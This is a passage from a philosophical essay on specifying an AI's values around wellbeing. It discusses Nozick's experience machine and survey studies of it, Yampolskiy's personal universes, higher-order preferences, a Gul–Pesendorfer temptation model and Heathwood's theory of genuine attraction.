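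The other, more troubling reason is that wireheading can change what a person wants. Kaufman adds in a footnote that he means people's current preferences, because someone wireheaded against her will may afterwards have an even stronger preference that it never stop, and may be glad to have that preference. The mother's horror at losing interest in her children would end once the current was switched on, so an AI that counts what she will want afterwards has a reason to go ahead.

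## The experience machine objection

An implant would take away the mother's interest in her children. Suppose a machine could instead give her a happier life in which she still loved and raised them, but the children were simulated. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a device, the experience machine, and for decades most philosophers believed this thought experiment was enough to refute hedonism.

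### Nozick's two versions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick described neuropsychologists who could stimulate a woman's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) quotes his original question of whether to plug in for life. The user would come out every two years to choose her next experiences. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

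Nozick changed some details in *The Examined Life* (1989), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes at length. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now provide the machines, which gives readers less reason to fear the operators. The user can also add a random device to make her life inside somewhat uncertain. She stays in for the rest of her life, without the breaks in the 1974 version. Those breaks had affected people's answers. In one survey of that version, 9 percent of those who refused gave reasons such as finding it depressing to come out every two years.

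The experience machine avoids one objection to wireheading, that constant stimulation would make a life monotonous and empty. Its user can be nervous before a first date, lose a chess match or grieve for a friend. Her life lacks only contact with real people and events, so nobody reads the novel she writes there, and the friend she grieves for never existed.

Hedonists hold that being in the experience machine makes no difference to how well a woman's life goes, as long as it feels just as good. The objection also applies to other theories on which only a person's mental states matter. One of these holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she believes she is getting what she wants, and a woman in the machine believes she is.

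### From refusing the machine to valuing reality

Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug into the machine. The deductive version of the argument against hedonism is that nearly all reasonable people value contact with reality as well as pleasure, so contact with reality is good for people in itself, and hedonism is therefore false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this argument because people valuing something doesn't prove that it is valuable. For example, most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

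A more careful version of the objection is an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse the machine, and the best explanation is that they care about reality for its own sake. The best explanation of why they care is that reality is good for them in itself.

Either step could fail. People might refuse for reasons that have little to do with reality, a possibility the surveys below test. Or they might care about reality for its own sake even though it doesn't make their lives better. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. For example, a child whose false friends keep letting her down might grow up wanting real ones even where false ones would be more fun. According to the encyclopedia, people who refuse the machine knowingly choose the less pleasant life, so Silverstein has to appeal to unconscious desires that nobody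 has shown to exist. The encyclopedia describes as plausible the weaker claim that some people refuse because the thought of plugging in distresses them.

An AI designer may not need the second step, the claim that reality makes people's lives go better. She needs it only if the AI is supposed to serve people's wellbeing. If she wants the AI to serve what people value, it is enough that they value reality.

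### What people choose

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students. Sixty-six, or 84 percent, preferred reality, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

The students also explained their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 percent of those who refused had rejected something the scenario told them to assume. Typical mistakes of this kind are worrying that the machine will break down or won't provide the promised bliss. Weijers judged that another 10 percent had exaggerated the scenario, but this group included students who found the machine unnatural, and its artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing. Excluding the 34 percent, about 22 students, leaves 44 who refused and 13 who accepted, so 77 percent would still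 refuse.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 71 percent of participants refused to enter the machine in a shorter version of the thought experiment. When they replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. But the pill, unlike the machine, doesn't cut people off from the world. A man who takes it still talks to his real brother, but in a much better mood than the conversation warrants. The encyclopedia therefore treats the pill as a separate thought experiment, about whether feelings should fit the situation. Still, the result suggests that people would accept an AI that lifted their mood more readily than one that replaced their surroundings.

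Philosophers refuse to enter the machine about as often as students do. In the 2020 survey in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77 percent of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter, or leaned that way, and 13 percent said they would. The question was whether they would enter, not whether entering would be good for them, and people often refuse for the sake of others. One philosopher in another study wrote of being unable to ignore "my husband and son".

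Felipe De Brigard's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) reverses the question, following an idea that Adam Kolber proposed in 1994. In its scenario, a student learns that she has been living in an experience machine all along. The operators apologise and explain that they connected her by mistake. She can stay connected and have her memory of the conversation erased, or go back to her real life. McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes part of the scenario's wording.

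De Brigard gave each version of the scenario to about 24 students. When real life was a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose to leave the machine. When it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. In a third version, which said only that life outside was nothing like the life the student had known, 59 percent chose to stay connected.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the prison result, in which 13 percent chose reality, as if it were the result for the reversed question in general. That overstates the effect, since a hedonist and most of her opponents would probably avoid the prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, because if most people cared enough about contact with reality to refuse a lifetime of bliss, more than half might have left a simulation to be rich in Monaco. But De Brigard never asked his students Nozick's original question, so any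 comparison has to use other people's answers.

### Are people just attached to the life they have?

De Brigard and Weijers both attribute much of the pattern to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) cites a study of two groups of electricity customers, one with reliable but expensive service and the other with cheaper, less reliable service. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability and marked one as the customer's current service. About 60 percent of each group preferred their current service, and only 6 percent preferred the other group's.

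Part of the explanation is that people give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. Suppose a man cares only about pleasure, his present life is worth 5 to him, and the machine would give him a life worth 9. If he counts the loss of his present life double, he weighs a loss of 10 against a gain of 9, so he refuses. Reality plays no part in his refusal, although he appears to be choosing it over pleasure. If he had started in the machine, he would weigh a loss of 18 against a gain of 5, so he would stay there.

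But if the machine offered him a life worth 12, doubling the loss would no longer be enough to make him refuse. Someone who refused no matter how good the life inside was would have to care about something besides pleasure. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also cites risk aversion, which could affect people who don't quite believe the machine would give them a wonderful life.

Rowland points out that the reversed question makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias now favours the machine. De Brigard's results therefore give some evidence of the bias, but they don't show what people would prefer without it.

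Weijers tried to remove bias toward either option. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society. About 55 percent of the 77 who answered chose the machine.

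Acceptance was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's scenario. In the slides for a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 16 points of the increase to rewriting the scenario to remove distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality. The even split, which was designed to neutralise the status quo, therefore explains less than a third of the increase.

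Asking people about a stranger does not obviously remove a bias. Weijers reasons that people judge more rationally when they feel detached. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Guido Löhr likewise notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Perhaps fear of change distorts their own choices. But people also have ideals that they don't expect strangers to share. For example, a woman who would never give up painting might tell an acquaintance to take the better-paid job. An AI that serves her preferences should not treat her devotion to painting as a mistake merely because she doesn't recommend it to others.

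### Reality or relationships?

The philosopher Basil Smith explained De Brigard's results differently. A person who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows and has to start again. Wanting to keep her existing relationships isn't an irrational bias and may be sensible. Smith ran his own version of the experiment with people from two countries and a wider range of backgrounds. His scenario stressed that participants would have to start anew if they left, and 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. He also criticized De Brigard for using small samples and saying little about how he carried out the experiments.

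Weijers tested the point about relationships in two online surveys of Americans, reported in the same slides. In the first, each machine held one person, who would enjoy the company of "enhanced versions" of her favourite people without meeting anyone real. Of 140 respondents, 42 percent thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place. The second survey added that respondents' family and friends had all entered machines of their own, and that respondents would never be in contact with them again, whatever they chose. Of 101 respondents to this version, 68 percent thought it best to accept.

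The rise suggests that much of what people want from reality is the particular people in it. This is a problem for opponents of hedonism who believe that people value reality as such, but it does little to support hedonism. In both surveys the machine offered a vastly more enjoyable life, including the experience of being with loved ones, so someone who cared only about experience would accept in both. People who would accept only after their real families had gone seem to want the real people, not just experiences of them. A hedonist could answer that the second survey also makes life outside lonelier, and so the machine more tempting. That may explain part of the rise, but it doesn't explain why most people in the first survey preferred the less enjoyable life.

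Smith also doubted that surveys can settle the matter, because someone filling in a form isn't really facing the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a calm respondent may judge better than a frightened one. That is a fair answer if the question is what is good for people, but a designer whose AI might one day make the offer would also need to know what frightened people choose.

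### Do philosophers judge better?

Defenders of Nozick's argument can say that philosophers have practice with thought experiments, so their answers should count for more than those of students or online volunteers. Löhr tested this expertise defence by giving philosophers and laypeople several versions of the machine. The encyclopedia reports that philosophers' answers were inconsistent across versions and only slightly more consistent than laypeople's. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of laypeople gave reasons that ignored or added to the scenario's stipulations, such as "Gf [girlfriend] would be sad".

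Philosophers may have their own bias, since many learned from textbooks that one shouldn't enter the machine. So the 77 percent of philosophers who refuse in the 2020 survey aren't much better evidence than the 84 percent of students who refuse in Weijers's study, though they do show that philosophers tend to share the reaction, whatever the cause.

### When both lives are equally pleasant

Philosophers disagree about bias partly because Nozick asks people to accept less reality in exchange for more pleasure. Some therefore compare two lives that feel the same. Roger Crisp asks us to imagine one person who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves her friends, and another who has exactly the same experiences in a machine. According to hedonism, the lives are equally good for the people living them, but most people seem to think the first is better.

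Rowland surveyed 81 people online using a modified version of the Boris scenario. Boris had spent half his life in the machine and half in real life, had had half of his most enjoyable experiences in each, and would be equally happy in either. Seventy-three respondents (90 percent) said he should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven appeared to have ticked the wrong box or to have thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

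A hedonist should answer that the choice makes no difference, but the form didn't offer that option. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that respondents had to explain their answers, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People who thought so would also be expected to split about evenly between the two boxes. This reply answers most of the objection.

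A choice that requires no sacrifice poses a harder problem of interpretation, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. Suppose a woman is 95 percent sure that hedonism is true. Boris does equally well either way if she is right, but he may do better in reality if she is wrong. She should therefore tell him to choose reality, although she probably believes that contact with reality is worthless in itself. Rowland has some evidence against this reading too, because most respondents explained that reality matters in itself. But even if they all meant it, a choice that requires no sacrifice doesn't measure how much reality matters to them.

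The freebie argument also implies that if an AI could either find a lonely man a real friend or, with the same effort, simulate one he would like just as much, it should find the real friend unless the designer is certain that hedonism is true. Real friends are usually harder to find, so the designer would soon need to know how much extra effort a real one is worth.

### What is left of the objection

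The experience machine no longer refutes hedonism on its own. The share of people who reject the machine falls from 84 percent to 58 percent in a version with fewer confounds, and to about 45 percent when they advise a stranger whose past is evenly split between the machine and reality. The argument depends on most reasonable people choosing reality over much greater pleasure, and in some versions they don't.

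These results don't support hedonism either. Rowland suggests that many people hold a mixed view, on which contact with reality is good in itself but a large amount of pleasure can outweigh it. Someone with this view could choose reality when both lives are equally happy, and still advise Boris to enter a vastly more enjoyable machine. The equal-pleasure survey is better evidence for the mixed view than De Brigard's results, which Rowland also takes to favour it. More of De Brigard's participants stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco, but a hedonist would predict that too, because prison is less pleasant.

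A specification that counts only experienced utility gives no weight to contact with reality. Few people seem to agree with that. Even in the Boris scenario, which Weijers designed to remove the known biases, nearly half the respondents put reality ahead of a far more enjoyable life. A hedonist can say that these respondents are mistaken about what is good for Boris, but a designer who agreed would still be building an AI that ignored something many people care about. The surveys don't establish how much weight contact with reality should get.

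Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gave a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world. Only 5.3 percent thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. This result fits the idea that people object more strongly to empty bliss than to a rich simulation. But the question was about everyone's future, which brings in moral beliefs, so we can't compare the figure directly with answers about one person's good.

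### Do desire theories escape?

The experience machine seems at first to support desire-satisfaction theory. A novelist wants people to read her book. In the machine she believes that thousands are reading it, but nobody is, so her desire is unfulfilled. The theory therefore explains why the machine would be bad for her, even though she never finds out.

How far this protects her depends on what she wants. If she desired only experiences, such as the feeling of being a successful novelist, the machine could fulfil all her desires, and the theory's verdict on her life would be the one a hedonist might give. Some people also want to plug in, including about 16 percent of Weijers's students and 13 percent of the philosophers in the 2020 survey. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, desire-satisfaction theory implies that these people would be better off in the machine, while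 most people judge that a life in the machine isn't a good one. Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg argued against desire theories in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association* (2017).

A desire theorist can use the surveys in her own defence. If status quo bias makes the judgement about the machine an unreliable guide to what is good for people, that judgement can't refute either hedonism or desire-satisfaction theory. But then she can't cite it as evidence that her theory is better than hedonism. She might also doubt that a willing user always gets what he wants. Inside the machine, he might want a new friend to recover from an illness, but the friend doesn't exist. If the theory counts desires formed in the machine, many of his desires could go unfulfilled even though he plugged in gladly.

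Objective-list theorists can say that the machine would be bad for people regardless of what they want. In the PhilPeople survey, 53 percent of the 967 philosophers who answered the question on wellbeing accepted or leaned towards an objective list, against 19 percent for desire satisfaction and 13 percent for hedonism. Desire satisfaction was not the most popular theory among these philosophers, although *AI Wellbeing* suggested it might be. But an AI built on an objective list would have to refuse the machine to people who sincerely want it.

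A specification based on higher-order preferences would let some people plug into the experience machine. Suppose a woman understands what plugging in involves, wants to do it and is glad that she wants to. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, she has no higher-order preference against what she wants, so the AI has reason to help her unless her other preferences outweigh this one. If she also wants to see her sister through a difficult year, for example, the AI might suggest waiting. A widower might long for the machine because it would let him experience life with his wife again, but wish he wanted to rebuild his life instead. That wish is a higher-order preference against plugging in, so the AI would give his longing less weight.

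The AI would have to look closely at why someone accepts the machine. In the first of Weijers's two online surveys, people who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to choose it. He tested many predictors without correcting for their number, so this result may be a fluke. If it holds up, some of the people most willing to leave reality might soon see their own lives more favorably with treatment, so their endorsement might not last even if it was sincere.

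A higher-order specification does not make the machine bad in itself. Someone who thinks that a life among simulated people is bad for anyone will object to this specification, as they do to hedonism, because an AI following it would help the willing woman enter. Someone more worried about an AI imposing a single idea of the good life may see that as an advantage.

### A universe for each person

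In *Personal Universes* (2019), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy proposes something close to an experience machine for everyone. He thinks people's conflicting preferences probably can't be merged without sacrificing somebody's interests. He suggests that a superintelligent AI should instead give each person a simulated universe that continually adjusts to what that person would want on reflection. This is an individual version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. One user could be a king and another could go on a dangerous adventure. A universe need not be fair or free of suffering if its owner wouldn't want it to be.

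People could enter as computer emulations, or keep their biological bodies while robots looked after them. The other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness. Users could visit one another's universes, or agree to share one that suits each of them somewhat less well and "divorce" if the arrangement fails. Yampolskiy assumes that the AI is well aligned and has already learned what each person values. He leaves open how living in a "fake" world would affect people's psychology and wellbeing.

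An AI that maximised experienced utility would permit personal universes, and would try to move everyone into one if nothing else produced more good feeling. Its universes would differ from Yampolskiy's. A climber might want a mountain that could really defeat her, but the AI would let her fail only when that made her life feel better overall. It would also allow her companions to be unconscious, no matter how much she would mind if she knew. If they were conscious, it would count their feelings too.

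Under a specification based on choices, the answer could depend on how the AI asked. If it offered universes to people living ordinary lives, most might refuse, as Weijers's students did. If it moved them first and then asked whether they wanted to leave, at least half might stay, as De Brigard's students did. An AI that only recorded the answers could therefore produce either result by choosing where people start. Its designer would have to decide whether the AI should respect people's attachment to their current lives as a preference or correct it as an error.

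Yampolskiy's standard is a person's extrapolated preferences, and many preferences concern the world outside. A father may want his actual daughter to be happy, and a doctor may want to cure real patients. A universe filled with unconscious characters satisfies neither preference. Yampolskiy claims that his solution is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's universes to suit them less well. The father and the doctor are counterexamples because they wish nobody ill but would still lose something they care about. Sharing a universe with his daughter, if she agreed, would help the father, but it would also bring back some of the conflicts between people that the proposal was meant to avoid.

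A higher-order specification would permit a personal universe for someone who wants one and endorses wanting it, but the AI would have to check that they also endorse its conditions. Yampolskiy thinks users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, because knowing it might make them feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. But a woman might be glad to enter and still not want to forget her real sister, or might accept companions without consciousness only if she could always tell which ones they were. The AI would need her approval before making her forget anything, even if she had already agreed to enter.

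Forgetting also makes it harder to leave. A woman who doesn't know that she is in a simulation can't ask to come out, and she would report great satisfaction from inside even if she would be appalled to learn the truth. Yampolskiy suggests also asking users for feedback outside the simulation, while they watch a recording of themselves in it. The AI could do this during the breaks in Nozick's 1974 version, when every two years it could restore the woman's memories and ask whether she wanted to go back in. By then all her friends would be inside, and De Brigard's results suggest that she might say yes partly for that reason, even if she would have refused the arrangement at the start.

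## When a person's experience and higher-order preferences conflict

A person who forgets that she is in a simulation may come to want things she would have rejected before she entered it. Conflicts between experience and higher-order preferences are easier to judge when the person's preferences stay the same. In the five cases below, the AI goes by the preferences each person has now.

| Case | If the AI serves experienced utility | If the AI serves higher-order preferences |
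|---|---|---|
| A woman scrolls through videos late at night and wishes she didn't want to | It lets her scroll if the fun outweighs tomorrow's tiredness, because only feelings count | It helps her lose the desire, because she wishes she didn't have it |
| A widow wants to feel her grief | It eases the grief, because grief hurts | It leaves the grief alone, because she wants to have it |
| A sculptor accepts misery for the sake of his work | It steers him towards a more cheerful life, because his misery lowers the total | It helps him keep working, because that is the desire he wants to act on |
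| A man's upbringing taught him to wish away his harmless sexual desires | It helps him lose the shame, or the desires, whichever leaves him feeling better | It helps him lose the desires, because he wishes he didn't have them |
| A patient would repeat the longer, more painful procedure because he remembers it as better | It arranges the shorter one, because that contains less pain | It has no clear instruction, because he has no view about which procedure he wants to want |

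The woman's experience and higher-order preferences conflict only if scrolling is pleasant on balance. Suppose an hour of videos adds 3 points of good feeling tonight. If the tiredness takes away 2 points tomorrow, an AI that serves her experience leaves the videos on. If it takes away 4, that AI has a reason to help her stop, as does an AI that serves her higher-order preferences.

Suppose a pill would end the widow's grief without dulling anything else or causing trouble later. She refuses it because she would hate to be cheerful a week after her husband's death. A hedonist can't defend her refusal by saying that she would lose the tender memories in her grief or that suppressed grief would come back, because the example rules out both. The hedonist therefore has to say she is mistaken about what is good for her.

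Unlike the widow, the sculptor doesn't want to feel bad. If a doctor could remove his misery and leave the work just as good, he would gladly accept, and under either specification the AI should look for such a treatment. The specifications conflict only when no such treatment exists. An AI that aimed to improve everyone's experience might still keep him working if thousands of people enjoyed his sculptures. But it would do so for the audience's sake, and would have the same reason to keep him working if he wanted to quit.

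The man in the fourth case is attracted to other men, and he learned as a boy that this was shameful. An AI that tries to improve how he feels will probably help him lose the shame, since relationships make many people happy. But this depends on what is easiest to change. If removing the attraction would leave him feeling slightly better than removing the shame, the AI would remove the attraction.

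The patient's preference is for a medical procedure, so it is first-order. To serve him, the AI has to find out why he prefers the longer procedure. If he only wants less pain, his memory has misled him, and showing him the minute-by-minute record of his pain should change his mind. If he sees the record and still prefers the procedure that leaves the better memory, an AI that minimised his pain would overrule him, unless the better memory spared him enough later distress to offset the extra pain.

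The woman and the man each have a first-order desire and a higher-order preference against it. Many people would want an assistant to help her stop scrolling but would be troubled if it helped him stop being attracted to men. If higher-order preferences take priority because they are higher-order, they have to take priority in both cases.

### A model of temptation

A formal model from economics fits the woman's problem well. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider someone who decides in the morning which options she will have later in the day. In their example, she prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger at noon, so she may choose a vegetarian restaurant. They call a set of options a menu, and she can rank menus as well as meals.

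Two numbers describe each option x. The first, u(x), is how good the option is by her own ranking when she has committed herself to it and has no alternative. The second, v(x), is how tempting it is when the time comes. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)], minus max over y in A of v(y).

When the time comes, she picks the option with the highest u + v, a compromise between her commitment ranking (u) and her temptation (v). The effort of resisting equals the temptation of the most tempting option minus the temptation of the one she picks.

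Suppose that for the woman with the phone, sleep has u = 5 and v = 0, and scrolling has u = 2 and v = 2. If the phone is locked away, the menu contains only sleep and scores 5 + 0 − 0 = 5. If the phone is on the bedside table, sleep has a u + v of 5 and scrolling has 4, so she sleeps. But scrolling is the most tempting option, with a v of 2, so the menu scores 5 − 2 = 3. She therefore prefers to lock the phone away, even though she would have resisted it.

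Suppose the app becomes more tempting and the v of scrolling rises to 4. Scrolling then has a u + v of 6, so she scrolls, and the menu scores 6 − 4 = 2. She would get the same score if scrolling were her only option, so the option to sleep no longer adds anything. Locking the phone away is now worth 3 points to her, up from 2.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive this formula from four conditions on how a person ranks menus, whose options may be lotteries. The first two are that she can rank all menus consistently and that her ranking is continuous. They resemble conditions in Kahneman and colleagues' theorem about experience. The third is independence, meaning that if she prefers menu A to menu B, she still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third menu. The fourth, Set Betweenness, allows for temptation. If she likes A at least as much as B, she likes the menu that combines their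 options no more than A and no less than B. Without temptation, she would like the combined menu exactly as much as A. In the first example, the combined menu scores 3, between sleep alone at 5 and scrolling alone at 2. The four conditions hold if and only if the formula represents her ranking, with u and v continuous and linear in the probabilities.

Set Betweenness can fail when temptations build up. A woman might be able to resist videos on one night and games on another, but not both on the same night. The formula counts only the most tempting option, so adding games that are no more tempting than the videos makes no difference in the model. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may be cumulative or random, but exclude those possibilities to stay close to standard theory.

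Earlier economists had treated such a person as a series of selves with different preferences. In those models, she is clearly better off only if every self is, so what she wants at breakfast doesn't automatically override what she wants at midnight. Gul and Pesendorfer's person has a single ranking of menus that doesn't change during the day, and removing a temptation she would rather not face makes her unambiguously better off. This would make an AI assistant's job much simpler. But the result depends on measuring her welfare by the ranking she makes before she is tempted, and the model includes no argument for giving that ranking priority.

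In this model, a v of 2 describes how strongly scrolling tempts her, not how much she enjoys it. Berridge's experiments suggest that she could be strongly tempted without much enjoyment. An AI that served her experience would therefore need separate information about how the videos and the sleep feel. If watching the videos would make her feel better overall than sleeping, that AI would leave the phone on the table, whatever the values of u and v.

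The model doesn't fully capture her higher-order preference either. If she lost all desire for videos, the v of scrolling would be 0 and the menu with both options would score 5, the same as the menu with the phone locked away. The model therefore treats locking the phone away as just as good as losing the desire, but the two aren't equally good for a woman who wishes she didn't want the videos.

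The same numbers could describe the man whose upbringing taught him to be ashamed. Suppose staying single has u = 5 and v = 0, and a relationship with another man has u = 2 and v = 2. He would rank the menu without the relationship higher, and an assistant that followed the model would help him avoid meeting potential partners.

### Why should the higher preference win?

Frankfurt argued that a person who forms a second-order volition identifies with one of her desires, making it more truly her own, and withdraws from the other. He thought the unwilling addict could meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug was not his own. On this view, an AI that removes the craving helps the addict against an outside force, which seems much easier to justify than favouring one of his wishes over another.

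Watson's objection that second-order volitions are just more desires applies here too. A man who has loved romantic comedies all his life might read one magazine article about masculinity and start wishing he didn't love them. It is hard to see why this new wish should count as what he really values merely because it is about another of his desires.

Watson's alternative starts from what a person thinks is worth doing. It works in the case of the romantic comedies, because the man probably still thinks they are worth watching, but it doesn't help the man who is ashamed of his attraction. Watson describes someone who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. Such a man doesn't value what he desires, so an AI that followed his values would oppose the desire, just as one that followed his higher-order preference would.

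Frankfurt came to agree that a desire's place in the hierarchy is not enough to give it authority. He said the authority comes from wholeheartedness, a lack of reservation or inner conflict, which he had already used to try to stop the regress of higher orders. An assistant can usefully check for this. If the woman says at breakfast that she wants to be rid of her habit but sounds doubtful when asked again on Saturday, she hasn't settled the matter, and the assistant shouldn't act as though she had. But an effective upbringing can leave a person with no doubts. Frankfurt also held that it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire, so he couldn't object that other people had put the wish there. Wholeheartedness can show that a person has made up their mind, but not that they have made it up well.

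In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder develop this point with cases in which the desire a person disowns is better than the principles he endorses. One is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has been taught to believe that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. Arpaly and Schroeder think he deserves credit because he acts out of concern for Jim, which is a deeper part of him than the principles he was taught. They propose that an action reflects on a person to the extent that the desires and beliefs behind it are well integrated with the rest of him, whether or not he endorses them.

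An AI that helped Huck become the obedient boy he thinks he should be would make him worse. The case is a limited test of value specifications because Arpaly and Schroeder are writing about praise and blame rather than wellbeing, and any decent AI would refuse because of what would happen to Jim. Arpaly gave an example without a victim in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000). Emily is convinced that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless, sad and unmotivated. The work doesn't suit her, and her feelings are responding to good reasons for leaving that she hasn't put together. She quits on an impulse, and only later sees that she was right to.

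If Emily had asked an assistant to help her want to study, one that served her higher-order preference would have tried to increase her motivation. One that watched how she felt might have noticed that her sadness lifted whenever she was away from the laboratory, which would have been evidence that her opinion of her own desires was mistaken.

Integration can also help distinguish the woman's case from the man's, though not with certainty. Her desire for the next video is connected to little else she cares about, while her wish to be free of it is connected to her sleep, her job and her self-respect. His attraction may be connected to hopes for love, companionship and a home, but his disapproval may be just as closely connected to his faith and his family. Both sides of his conflict would then involve much of what he cares about. An AI that considered only which side was better connected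 could side against either his attraction or his disapproval.

### Only the desires that appeal

Both sides of the dispute about authority assume that the AI has to find out which of a person's desires represent her. A desire theorist can drop that assumption and ask only which desires make the person's life go better when fulfilled. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, counts a person's actual desires, both first-order and second-order, rather than idealised ones. Of these, he excludes only desires for things that have no real appeal to her.

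Heathwood separates two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, and she wants one thing more than another if she would choose it over the other. In the sense of genuine attraction, she wants what appeals to her and what she looks forward to with at least some enthusiasm. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines finishing a morning's work and longing for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and he goes to see the man with a sinking heart. Gosling most wanted to visit in the behavioural sense, since nobody made him go, but he felt no genuine attraction to visiting. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction bears on how well Gosling's life goes.

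One of Heathwood's test cases is a smoker who quits. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but his desire not to smoke is stronger and he holds out. At every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet he would call it a terrible month. Heathwood supposes that the man then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, so he gained nothing from quitting and his last month was worse for it. Heathwood's theory explains why the month was worse, since cigarettes appealed to the man and abstaining did not.

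This affects how an AI would justify helping the smoker. If acting on the desire one wants to act on were good in itself, the month would have been a success. On Heathwood's view, the AI would be giving him a bad month in exchange for better years, which is worthwhile only if those years do turn out better.

Heathwood's treatment of addiction conflicts more directly with higher-order preferences. Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes him wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose. The desire, the dose and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and he has a lifetime's supply. A theory that adds up all fulfilled desires implies that Parfit has benefited him. Heathwood replies that such a man takes the drug without enthusiasm, so his desire is merely behavioural and fulfilling it does him no good. But if the drug does appeal to him and has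 no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him "even if the addict wishes not to have the addiction". He compares it to introducing someone to a hobby that he comes to love.

On this view, if the man longs to be free of his addiction, that longing is also an attraction, and leaving it unfulfilled is bad for him. But it doesn't automatically override the attraction he feels towards the drug.

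An assistant that followed Heathwood would consider how the woman feels as she watches her thirtieth video. Her desire for the next one counts only if she still enjoys the prospect of it. If she is swiping out of habit, with no interest in what comes next, even a mild longing to stop would outweigh it. For the sculptor, it matters whether the work excites him or whether he grimly feels that he has to do it. The case of the ashamed man remains difficult. If he accepts the teaching dispassionately, as a duty, his wish to lose the attraction doesn't count. If the teaching has made his own desires repel him, that revulsion counts, so a harsher upbringing would give his wish more weight.

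Heathwood's view is close to hedonism in some respects. He thinks that when a person has this kind of desire for something and believes she has got it, she takes pleasure in it. But as in other desire theories, the desire must actually be fulfilled, so the novelist in the experience machine still loses out.

Heathwood considers whether he has excluded too much. Suppose a being plays excellent chess and always tries to win, but takes no joy in winning and doesn't mind losing. He argues that winning doesn't benefit this being, just as it didn't benefit IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He suspects that people who disagree are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who seems cold but does care about things.

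A severely depressed woman is a harder example. Nothing appeals to her, but she still gets her children to school and judges that their education matters. On Heathwood's theory, getting them there does her little or no good while the numbness lasts. He could say that this is part of what makes depression so bad. Even so, an AI that weighed people's wishes by their enthusiasm would give hers the least weight when she may find it hard to defend those wishes herself. Someone can accept his theory of wellbeing and still think an AI should follow her instructions about her children.

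Attraction is also harder to detect than choices, which is partly why economists have favoured the behavioural sense. Heathwood rightly answers that being easy to measure is no sign that a theory of welfare is true, but whoever builds the assistant still has to deal with the measurement problem.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

The sculptor would be a minor problem for hedonism if almost nobody were like him. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) asked people which of two hypothetical options they would choose and which would make them happier. One scenario offered a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, or one paying $140,000 that allowed six. The study surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative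 telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University.

On average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. The mismatches were mostly in one direction. In the Denver sample, 12 percent expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher-paid job, and only 1 percent did the opposite. In the telephone survey, the figures were 7 percent and 1 percent.

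The students answered ten scenarios. The percentages below leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Would choose the second, but expected the first to make them happier | Would choose the first, but expected the second to make them happier |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |
| A visit home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
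| Fame after death or an easier life with more income | 17% | 8% |
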